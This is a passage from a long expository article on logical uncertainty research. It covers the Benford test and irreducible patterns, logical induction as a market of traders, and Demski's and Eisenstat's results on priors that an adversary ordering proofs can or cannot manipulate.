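The approximation is too slow to be practical. Stage 3 uses 64 coin flips, which have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible outcomes, and stage 5 uses 1,024 flips, which have about 10^308. The 100-bit program W is unlikely to appear much before stage 100, and by stage 103 the number of flips alone is about 10^62. The version on the forum gives its proof checker even more time. The number of steps allowed at stage t is a tower of t twos, which is 65,536 for t = 4 and about 10^19,728 for t = 5.

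The external reviewer who questioned the second condition also complained that the algorithm takes double-exponential time and that the paper never discusses this. Soares replied that nobody was looking for a practical algorithm. He said that existing ideals of induction were uncomputable, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" by comparison, which he counted as progress. That is fair as a comparison with Solomonoff's prior, but a computer could already run Demski's 2012 program, so the revision's contribution is the guarantee about patterns.

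That guarantee concerns only what happens eventually. An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that an inductively coherent program can still be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. The external reviewer suspected that no program can tell how close an early estimate is to its limit. This is right, for the same reason as with Demski's original prior.

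The time the approximation takes to learn a pattern also has no computable bound. Suppose a program could take any program that prints only theorems and compute a stage after which the estimates for the printed sentences stay above 0.9. Apply it to the program that prints a sentence A over and over, and to the one that prints "not A", and take the later of the two stages. If A is provable, its estimate at that stage is above 0.9. If A is refutable, the estimate for "not A" is above 0.9, so the estimate for A is below 0.1, since the set never contains both. This would give a program that answers 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every refutable sentence, and no such program exists.

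### Nothing about frequencies

If each digit had a probability of 1/10, the estimates for Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The third condition requires only that the estimates add up to 1, so a program that gave 1, 0 and 0 at every stage until it had computed the digit would also satisfy it.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) therefore treats frequencies as a separate problem, which a companion paper solved by a quite different method. *Strict Dominance* conjectures that natural approximations of the revised prior get frequencies wrong because they favor programs that withhold predictions. A program that predicts every digit risks being eliminated each time the search settles one, even if its predictions have the right frequencies. A program that predicts nothing before the next unsettled digit avoids this risk, so programs with no record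 of successful predictions can determine most of the estimate.

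## The Benford test and the turn to logical induction

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar et al., October 2015) proposed a test of whether an algorithm can get frequencies right before any proof is found, which the revised prior cannot do. The test requires good probabilities for a sequence of sentences about numbers far too large to compute, and the paper gives an algorithm that passes it.

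### First digits of enormous numbers

The numbers are written in a notation for fast-growing operations. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑k means 3ᵏ. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3↑↑k is a tower of k threes. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and so on. The nth number in the sequence, written 3↑ⁿ3, has n arrows between two threes. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

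The nth sentence of the test states that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1 per cent for 1 and 4.6 per cent for 9. The powers of 3 provably obey this law, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1. The first digit of 3ᵏ depends only on the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first digit is a 1 when the fractional part is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

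Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, so someone who must answer quickly should say about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if it always answers within a time limit and its probability for the nth sentence tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The time limit may grow as fast as 3↑ᵏN, where N is the sentence's position in a fixed list of all sentences and k is any fixed number of arrows. But the sequence gains an arrow at every step, so its numbers eventually outgrow any such limit.

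Nobody has proved that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the conference version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) think it likely and add that any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys the law would work as well. A program can also pass the test just by storing the number 0.301 and printing it for these sentences. The paper therefore defines a generalised test, which covers every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin.

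### Why a coherent limit is not enough

The change that spoiled the estimates for the digit triples can also make a program that approximates a coherent prior fail the Benford test. At stage n, the altered program assigns probability 1/2 to the nth Benford sentence and all later ones, which leaves every limit unchanged.

The axioms decide every Benford sentence, so in the limit each one has probability 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program can easily reach those limits by searching for proofs, which is why earlier work on approximable priors concentrated on the sentences that the axioms leave open. The conference version adds a simpler example, a question from a class in which the answer has been "yes" 25 per cent of the time. A quick answer should be close to 0.25, but a prior with the right limits may never give that answer.

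The Benford test also goes further than the frequency requirement of December 2013. Hahn's mathematician was told that 90 per cent of the sentences were true, whereas the program in the Benford test has to infer the frequency from the cases it has already settled.

### Sequences that look like coin tosses

The generalised test needs a definition of "looks like tosses of a biased coin". Garrabrant and colleagues work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. They call an infinite set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

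- ZFC proves or refutes every sentence in the set.
- Some program can recognise the members of the set within the time limit T(N).
- No program that works within the same time limit can pick out a part of the set in which the share of provable sentences stays away from p.

The third condition has an exact form. Suppose a program of k bits selects sentences from the set, and let r be the share of provable ones among the first m that it selects. Then for some constant c, which must be the same for all programs and all m from 3 upwards,

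|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

If c is 1 and the program has 20 bits, the share may differ from p by about 0.03 after a million sentences and by about 0.003 after 100 million. The allowed difference is larger for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will by chance select sentences whose share is far from p. The difference shrinks at a rate taken from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of random tosses strays from its expected value. The paper proves that if independent coin tosses decided which sentences were provable, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

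The third condition excludes, for example, sentences about the ordinary powers of 3. The sentences "the first digit of 3ᵏ is a 1", for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are true about 30.1 per cent of the time. But a short program can quickly select only the true ones by computing the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3. The sentences are therefore not an irreducible pattern, and a good reasoner should compute the answers instead of assigning them probability 0.301. The test uses numbers written with many arrows because no such shortcut seems to exist for them. The claim that the sentences about these numbers form an irreducible pattern is a further conjecture.

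### How the algorithm chooses a probability

To assign a probability to the Nth sentence, the algorithm looks for a simple class of similar sentences and counts how many of them are provable. Choosing the class is difficult because every sentence belongs to many. The algorithm scores each candidate probability P, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N, using pairs of short programs, X and Y. Both programs must accept the Nth sentence within the time limit. X defines a possible class of similar sentences, and Y defines a possible way to narrow it.

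For each pair, the algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that both programs accept and runs a proof search on each. It stops at the first one that it cannot settle in time. (If it skipped over hard cases, the easy ones might give a misleading frequency.) Let Q be the number of settled sentences, F the share of them that are provable, and K(X) and K(Y) the lengths of the two programs in bits. The penalty for the pair is the larger of two numbers:

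- K(X), the length of the program that proposes the class;
- |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)), which measures how badly P fits the count.

For every Y, the algorithm finds the X with the smallest penalty. P's score is the largest of these penalties, and the algorithm prints the P with the lowest score.

For example, suppose a 20-bit program Z recognises an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301, and consider the pair in which X and Y are both Z. After a million settled sentences, the misfit for P = 0.5 is about 6. This is less than the program's length of 20 bits, so 0.5 and 0.301 both have a penalty of 20. After 100 million, the misfit for 0.5 is about 58, so its penalty is also about 58, while the penalty for 0.301 is still 20.

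The proof also rules out the possibility that some other X finds a class that suits a wrong value, such as 0.5, and lets that value win. For the right value, X can always be Z, whose penalty stays below some constant C for every Y, by the definition of an irreducible pattern. For a wrong value, the proof sets Y to Z. Any X longer than C bits then has a penalty above C because of its length alone. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and each selects a part of the pattern in which the frequency is again 0.301, so its misfit eventually exceeds C too. From then on, every value that differs from 0.301 by more than a given margin loses.

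### The guarantee and what it costs

The theorem is that for every irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's output for the Nth sentence tends to p as N runs through the pattern. If the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀ 2, the algorithm also passes the original test, without having that value built in.

The algorithm's running time is at most a constant times T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The factor N⁴ comes from trying about N candidate probabilities and up to N programs in each of the two roles, and then scanning up to N earlier sentences for each combination. This is polynomial in N if T is, but N is a sentence's position in a list of all sentences, and that position grows exponentially with the sentence's length. A 40-bit sentence may be at around position 10¹², which makes N⁴ about 10⁴⁸.

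Learning is even slower, because the proof depends on settled cases from the pattern, and no one can settle more than the first two Benford sentences. Both are false, since neither 27 nor 7,625,597,484,987 begins with a 1. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a value near 0.301 at any N that a real computer could handle.

The algorithm also gives each sentence a single estimate and never revises it. The paper therefore studies its long-run behaviour on a sentence A through the sequence of equivalent sentences A, "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on. The estimates along this sequence tend to 1 if A is provable and to 0 if A is refutable. If A is undecided, it is unclear whether they converge. The 2015 paper ends with the question of whether any program can pass the generalised test and also converge on every sentence to the values of a coherent function.

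### Two solutions that did not fit together

Estimates that match the frequencies sometimes respect logical relations as well. Each number in the Benford sequence has nine sentences about its first digit, one for each digit from 1 to 9, and exactly one is true. If the sentences for each digit form an irreducible pattern, the algorithm's estimates tend to 0.301, 0.176, 0.125 and so on down to 0.046, which add up to 1. But if a sequence of sentences has no stable frequency, the estimates for a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. The conference version calls this the main drawback of the approach.

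The revised prior, by contrast, is inductively coherent, so its probabilities come to reflect such relations before it can prove them, but it need not give any of the nine sentences a sensible probability. In 2016, MIRI reported that its researchers could solve each of these two subproblems of logical uncertainty separately, but that the methods for one did not seem to help with the other and the two solutions looked hard to reconcile.

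By then MIRI had a more general solution to the frequency problem, from Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. They treated it as a task in which a program sees the results of small computations and has to predict those of large ones, with no limit on how long it waits for each answer. *Logical Induction* gives an example of why long waits cause trouble. Sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster have the same truth value, which depends on whether some distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, and if they are all true, a rival who guessed "true" throughout will look far better by luck alone.

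The remedy was to judge forecasters only on predictions spaced widely enough that each answer is known before the next prediction that counts. In the example, this means using about one sentence from each cluster. The resulting algorithm converges to the best available predictions, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak. MIRI described the Benford paper as a limited early version of this work. The remaining problem was to find one algorithm that handled both relations and frequencies.

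### Treating probabilities as prices

Logical induction answered that question in the same year. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Prices change from day to day as a theorem prover publishes more theorems. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day n, using a number of steps polynomial in n. Its orders must be a continuous function of the prices.

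A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values still compatible with the published theorems. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

A trader can now profit from both kinds of error. If exactly one of three sentences is true and each is priced at 40 cents, a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out $1, whichever sentence is true. The profits have no limit if similar triples keep appearing at such prices. If the price of each Benford sentence stays at 50 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover settles that sentence, and then sell a share of a later one. It pays out about 30 cents per share on average, so it gains about 20 cents. The wait between sales may be extremely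 long, but the criterion sets no deadline.

### Seventeen requirements

*Logical Induction* begins with a list of 17 requirements from earlier work on logical uncertainty, some of it from the 1950s and 1960s. The table lists each requirement and how Garrabrant and colleagues judge their own algorithm against it.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | A program computes and refines the probabilities | Met |
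| 2. Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities are coherent | Met |
| 3. Approximate coherence | Known relations roughly hold before the proofs arrive | Met |
| 4. Statistical patterns | Probabilities match the frequencies of similar claims | Met |
| 5. Calibration | About 80 per cent of claims with probability 0.8 are true | Met |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | No extreme probabilities without a proof | Met |
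| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | Infinite, consistent lists of axioms that a program can print have positive joint probability | Met |
| 8. Universal inductivity | The final probabilities dominate Solomonoff's M | Met |
| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities behave sensibly | Met |
| 10. Introspection | The reasoner knows its own probabilities | Met |
| 11. Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later probabilities to be better | Met |
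| 12. Approximate inexploitability | No practical betting scheme wins without limit | Met |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a general law tends to 1 as its cases accumulate | Not met |
| 14. Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15. Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its effort at the questions that matter | Not met |
| 16. Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
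| 17. Old evidence | Facts already known can support a new theory | Unclear |

The paper uses this list to assess the earlier priors. The prior of Hutter and his co-authors fails the first requirement because it has no computable approximation. Demski's 2012 prior does better, and Garrabrant and colleagues adopt its framework and credit Demski with the first formal statement of the seventh requirement that they know of. They acknowledge that his algorithm is already coherent in the limit, so they do not present that property as an advance. They value logical induction mainly because its probabilities become reasonable early, ahead of the theorem prover. They consider inductive coherence a much weaker version of what their own criterion implies.

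Garrabrant and colleagues published a shorter account in 2017, which lists only the first 12 requirements and reports that logical inductors satisfy all of them. It omits exactly the five that they count as failures or leave open in the longer paper, so this result is partly due to the shorter list. A better argument for the criterion is that the algorithm was designed to meet only the first and twelfth requirements, and the other ten follow from these two. In the 2016 paper, they acknowledge that people could disagree about how well the algorithm meets some of the requirements, since several hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

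### Coherence and logical relations

The prices of a logical inductor converge, and their limits are coherent. If the price of a provable sentence settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents each time. Similar strategies would profit from violations of the other rules of coherence.

Unlike approximability, the criterion also restricts the estimates before they converge. The program described in the discussion of inductive coherence gives probability 1 to all three sentences in every distant triple. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $3 and pay out only $1, so that program is not a logical inductor. The same reasoning covers any linear relation between truth values that a fast program can write down. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even while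 nobody can tell which three are true.

None of this restricts the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all changed to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day. In this respect, logical induction is no better than the earlier priors.

### General laws and Π1 sentences

Logical inductors assign probabilities to general laws much as Demski's prior does. In the limit, every sentence that the axioms do not refute has a probability of at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This is close to the lower bound that participants in the December 2013 workshop asked for. The bound also applies to the sentence K, which implies every instance of a law but also implies that the law is false, so the law's probability again stays below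 1. The probability of the next instance still approaches 1, because the law has a positive probability from the start and implies every instance.

For the same reason, a true Π1 sentence that the axioms do not prove never reaches probability 1. For example, a logical inductor based on PA leaves the probability that PA is consistent strictly between 0 and 1. A better algorithm would not remove this limitation, since the arguments around Sawin and Demski's theorem apply to every coherent, approximable prior.

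A logical inductor does learn any bounded version of the claim that PA is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof in PA with up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" tends to $1. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including ZFC if it is consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this result alone is not impressive, because a program that labels every theory consistent until someone refutes it would also achieve it. Recognizing inconsistent theories is harder. If a fast program lists one inconsistent theory after another, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n. The naive program would keep labeling each of these theories consistent until someone found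 the contradiction.

### Frequencies

The theorem on frequencies resembles the one from 2015. If the axioms decide every sentence in a quickly computable sequence, and the truth values look random with frequency p, then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. The paper's example uses digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. If there is no good way to predict these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The prices of the Benford sentences should likewise tend to about 30 cents if their truth values look random in this sense.

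That sense differs slightly from the one in the Benford paper. In an irreducible pattern, the frequency of true sentences must stay about the same in every selection a program can make within the time limit T(N). For a logical inductor, it must also stay the same in selections that depend on the market's own prices, such as "all the sentences that cost more than 50 cents on their day". Computing those prices can take far longer than any trader has. A second version of the theorem considers only widely spaced selections, as the work on delayed answers did, so it also applies to the clusters. If the digits are hard to predict, the price of each sentence in a distant cluster tends to 50 cents.

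Neither version settles the 90 per cent example of 2013, in which φ was a property that the axioms leave open. The theorems apply only to infinite sequences of sentences that the axioms decide, so they do not guarantee that φ(7) gets a probability near 0.9. They do solve the problem of frequencies among provable and refutable sentences, which include most of the mathematical examples.

### Speed

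On day n the algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines n traders into one large trader, giving less weight to those later in its list. It then searches through sets of prices until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth values are. The total gain over all days therefore stays below $1. To check each set of prices, the algorithm has to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, and 40 sentences have about 10¹² combinations. The paper calls the running time "abysmal" but gives no formula for it. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

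As with the revised prior, there is no computable bound on how long the estimates take to become accurate, because a program could use such a bound to decide which sentences are provable.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer their logical induction algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's prior, an ideal for prediction that nobody can run. Even as an ideal, a logical inductor leaves out part of what a mathematician does, because it cannot direct its computation at one question. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can spend a week on sentences that might imply or refute it.

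## What happens when such a prior is updated on proofs

No program can compute a prior that is coherent with PA, but a program can compute one that is coherent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", because truth tables decide everything that follows from those rules. A natural way to use a computable prior is for a reasoner to start with one that is coherent only with these rules, then apply Bayes' rule to each theorem as a theorem prover finds it. By May 2016 Demski had shown in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push such a reasoner's belief in an unproved sentence up and down forever without telling it anything false.

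The early priors did not learn from proofs in this way. Demski's 2012 program, for example, takes in new proofs by searching longer and rejecting more of the sentences it draws. Christiano had noticed that, under such methods, a theorem can affect a reasoner differently depending on whether its own theorem prover or an outside one found the proof. He called this awkward consequence the paradox of ignorance. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski adds that a reasoner whose later beliefs will predictably depart from Bayes' rule expects, by its present probabilities, to do worse, so it would switch to Bayes' rule if it could rewrite itself.

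### How an implication lowers the odds

Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. The four combinations of truth values then have probability 1/4 each. Learning the theorem "A implies B" rules out "A and not B". A is true in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls to 1/3.

The odds of A have gone from 1:1 to 1:2, because A lost half of its cases and "not A" lost none. A second theorem of this kind, with a new B, makes the odds 1:4 and the probability 1/5. A third such theorem makes the probability 1/9, and after ten it is 1/1,025. A theorem of the form "B implies A" removes half of the cases in which A is false, so it doubles the odds of A.

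A proof can sometimes be a good reason to lower the probability of an axiom it uses. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who finds the result incredible may come to doubt the axiom.

But the theorem need not be related to A. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture and B be "N is composite", where N is a huge composite number that the reasoner has not tried to factor. "Goldbach's conjecture implies that N is composite" is a theorem because N is composite, and learning it lowers the conjecture's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. If the reasoner then learns that N is composite, only "A and B" and "not A and B" remain, and the probability returns to 1/2. If the reasoner had learned that N is composite first, the implication would have changed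 nothing. An adversary therefore needs a steady supply of theorems that the reasoner does not yet know, and must present the implications before the theorems themselves.

The crudest prior treats every sentence as a separate coin flip, so it is easy to find proofs that shift the probability of a sentence A. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* points out that, for any new C, proving "A implies (A or C)" halves the odds of A, and proving "(A and C) implies A" doubles them. The probability of A can then converge only to 0 or 1, and if A is undecidable, the order of the proofs determines which. A prior that respects truth tables already assigns both implications probability 1, so an adversary has to find other implications.

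### Why every computable prior is vulnerable

Such theorems always exist. Demski credits the following result mainly to Garrabrant. It makes three assumptions about the prior P:

- A program can compute P.
- P is coherent with respect to the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- P gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0, a condition that Demski calls weak non-dogmatism.

For any sentence A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, updating on one list of theorems can then bring A's probability as close to 0 as one likes, and updating on another can bring it as close to 1 as one likes.

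The proof looks for a theorem t whose probability given A is at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, this argument gives a bound slightly above 1/2, but joining two such theorems with "and" brings it below.)

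Since t is a theorem, so is "A implies t". Updating on it rules out at least half of the probability that A is true and none of the probability that A is false, so the odds of A fall by at least half. The updated prior still meets all three assumptions, so the adversary can repeat the step. Updating on a theorem of the form "not A implies t" at least doubles the odds of A. As long as neither A nor its negation reaches probability 0, the adversary can keep lowering and raising the odds forever.

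The danger affects both provable and undecidable sentences. A reasoner can become almost certain that a provable sentence is false, and stay that way until it sees the proof.

Garrabrant had used the same halving step in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, without assuming that a program can compute the probabilities. The construction starts with an undecided sentence s and a sentence r that the axioms do not connect with it. Given s, either r or "not r" has a probability of at most 1/2. Adding the axiom that s implies the less probable one at least halves the odds of s. Repeating this infinitely often with new sentences produces a theory that still leaves s undecided, but the odds of s must be 0. One commenter disputed that a good prior must be able to condition on theories like this one, which a program may be unable to list. But the same obstacle can arise when a reasoner thinks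 about computations too large for it to run, which a commenter found worrying in practice.

### Learning that a proof exists

Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t itself. He had argued for this approach in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, on the grounds that it treats a proof as an ordinary fact about the world, with the same effect whichever computer finds it. Updating this way removes Christiano's paradox.

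The prior in that post draws sentences at random, like the 2012 prior, but tests them for consistency only in a logic of provability called GLS. GLS contains the rules of propositional logic, some rules about what PA can prove, and the principle that whatever PA proves is true. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so it can also compute the prior to any desired accuracy.

The simple trick does not carry over directly to proofs. It worked because "not A" guarantees that "A implies t" is true. But PA may be unable to *prove* "A implies t" even when "not A" is true, so learning that a proof exists may count against "not A" as well.

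Demski therefore works with the sentence "PA does not refute A". If PA refutes A, it also proves that A implies anything, so every case in which PA refutes A survives the update. For the other cases, Demski picks a theorem t such that "PA does not refute t" has a probability of at most 1/2, given that PA does not refute A. If PA proved "A implies t" and refuted t, it would refute A. Learning that PA proves "A implies t" therefore removes at least half of the cases in which PA does not refute A. In GLS, A can be true only if PA does not refute it, so the probability of A must fall too.

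The assumptions are that a program can compute P, that P is coherent with respect to GLS, and that P gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0. The theorem then has three parts:

1. If "PA does not refute A" has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some list of theorems drives P(A) as close to 0 as one likes.
2. If "PA proves A" has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some list drives P(A) as close to 1 as one likes.
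3. Given any sequence of theorems, one can insert further theorems so that the probability of some sentence comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, again and again, and never converges.

The third part needs a sentence for which the reasoner never rules out either a proof or a refutation. Such sentences exist, because otherwise a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting for the reasoner to rule out a proof or a refutation, which no program can do. Eventually telling the reasoner every theorem of PA does not help, because the original sequence may already contain them all.

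### One list defeats them all

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* describes a simple strategy for the adversary that works against every prior of this kind. The adversary goes through all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and presents "A implies t₁", then "A implies t₂", then "A implies t₃", continuing in this way for each theorem.

This is easiest to see for a reasoner that conditions on the theorems themselves. After n steps, the remaining cases of A are those in which t₁ to tₙ all hold. Suppose their total probability tended to a limit above 0. Then, given A and enough of the theorems, the probability that all the other theorems hold would be above 2/3. Every theorem would therefore have a probability above 2/3 and every refutable sentence one below 1/3, so a program could again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. The total must therefore tend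 to 0, while conditioning removes no probability from the cases of "not A".

Any computable prior gives probability 0 to the set of all complete theories that are consistent with PA. A richer prior such as Solomonoff's M does not help, since conditioning on all the theorems at once would mean dividing 0 by 0. Fallenstein suggested mixing programs that have a halting oracle. These programs do give consistent theories a positive probability, but no program can approximate the mixture.

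A reasoner with far more computing power might predict exactly which list the adversary will present and still be unable to give the whole list a positive probability. It is safe only if it proves each theorem before receiving it and does not let the adversary influence the order of its search. Even then, the order in which its theorem prover finds theorems could mislead it, and Demski worried more about this than about deliberate deception.

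Some orders are harmless. One reader observed that a prover might always follow "A implies t" with "not A implies t". Together these are equivalent to t, so in the coin-flip example the probability of A would only alternate between 1/2 and 1/3.

### Giving up Bayes' rule, or changing the evidence

In June 2016 Demski decided that he had overrated Bayes' rule. He wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that his prior removed the conflict between conditioning and learning from proofs but gave up essentially every other good property. He now thought it was enough for a reasoner to trust its later beliefs. If it learns only that its later probability for A will be 0.7, it should adopt 0.7 now. It does not need to know in advance how a particular proof will change its beliefs. Logical inductors have a form of this self-trust, and they revise their probabilities through trading instead of conditioning.

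The alternative was to keep Bayes' rule and change what the reasoner conditions on. Someone at MIRI had remarked that the reasoner was ignoring the source of its information. If a person shows you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion about the rest should depend on whether that person picked the balls at random.

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the source into account. Demski presented it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, noting that much of the text came from Eisenstat's notes. Eisenstat's version changes the random-theory prior in two ways. The process discards a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts the ones already kept. When the nth theorem t arrives, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence in the list of kept sentences is t".

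Truth tables always give an answer, and the number of draws needed to settle A with any given probability has a known bound, so a program can compute the probabilities to any accuracy.

The new way of conditioning treats the theorems as if they were random draws. After n theorems, the process continues drawing exactly as if it had started with them as axioms, so for this prior, conditioning on a proof has the same effect as adding an axiom.

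If the theorems so far do not settle A, the next draw could be either A or "not A", so P(A) is at least the weight of A and at most 1 minus the weight of "not A". These limits hold for any order of proofs.

For example, suppose A and "not A" have equal weight, B₁ and its negation each have half that weight, B₂ and its negation each have a quarter, and so on, and ignore all other sentences. The table shows P(A) as the prior is updated on the theorems "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and "A implies B₃" in turn.

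| Implications learned | Independent coin flips | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.363 |

After the first implication, the next draw that matters is A or "not A" with probability 1/3 each, and B₁ or "not B₁" with probability 1/6 each. Drawing A makes A true, and drawing B₁ leaves the probability of A at 1/2, so P(A) = 1/3 + 1/12, or about 0.417. However many implications follow, the next draw that matters is A with probability greater than 1/4, so P(A) stays above 1/4.

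This does not contradict the theorem about computable priors. If the reasoner conditioned on the truth of each theorem, the same prior would meet all of that result's assumptions, and an adversary could manipulate its probabilities. But "not A" guarantees only that "A implies B₁" is true, not that it comes next in the list.

### Why the probabilities converge

If the theorems eventually imply A or its negation, A's probability converges. The harder case is when they imply neither. Suppose A has weight 0.001. Some finite set of sentences includes A and has all but 0.00001 of the total weight. In repeated draws, A then comes up before any sentence outside the set about 99 per cent of the time.

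There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so after some stage the theorems have ruled out every assignment they ever will. From then on, a new theorem can affect P(A) only if the process draws a sentence from outside the set before it settles A, so it can change P(A) by at most about one percentage point. Choosing a larger set makes the remaining changes arbitrarily small, so P(A) converges.

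The limit depends on which theorems arrive, not on their order. If every theorem of PA eventually arrives, the limit is coherent with respect to PA. It equals the random-theory prior that starts from PA's axioms and uses the same drawing weights, because truth tables applied to all the theorems exclude exactly the sentences that PA would exclude. As with the earlier priors, no program can compute how long convergence takes.

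### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

The reasoner never learns anything about the source of the theorems it sees. After a thousand theorems of the form "A implies B", it still expects the next one to be drawn from the original weights. One reader, commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, called this way of avoiding the problem a bit of a cheat.

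Another reader objected that the limits are very loose for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a weight above 0.001. For all the others, the guarantee allows swings from below 0.001 to above 0.999, though these must eventually die out.

The prior also has the problem with frequencies that Hahn described in 2013. Adding the 90 per cent statement as an axiom now has the same effect as conditioning on it, and the probability of a short case such as φ(7) stays near 0.5.

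The reasoner also cannot come to trust a program that prints only theorems, whereas one using the revised prior of 2014 can. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted in February 2018, Appel tries to add this ability. His process draws programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a fixed time, and discards any that reject the theorems seen so far. The time limit keeps the probabilities computable. However, Appel found that a program can accept every theorem for a long time and then reject both a sentence and its negation, and the process then cannot continue under that rule. Demski still regarded logical induction as the best available theory, though he hoped that simple random processes would turn out to have more of its properties.

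### The floor of 2012

Eisenstat's prior resists manipulation because every sentence that remains possible keeps a probability of at least its own drawing weight. Demski's prior already had this property in 2012. The same property keeps general laws below certainty, because the negation of an unproved law also keeps at least its own weight, however many instances the reasoner has seen.
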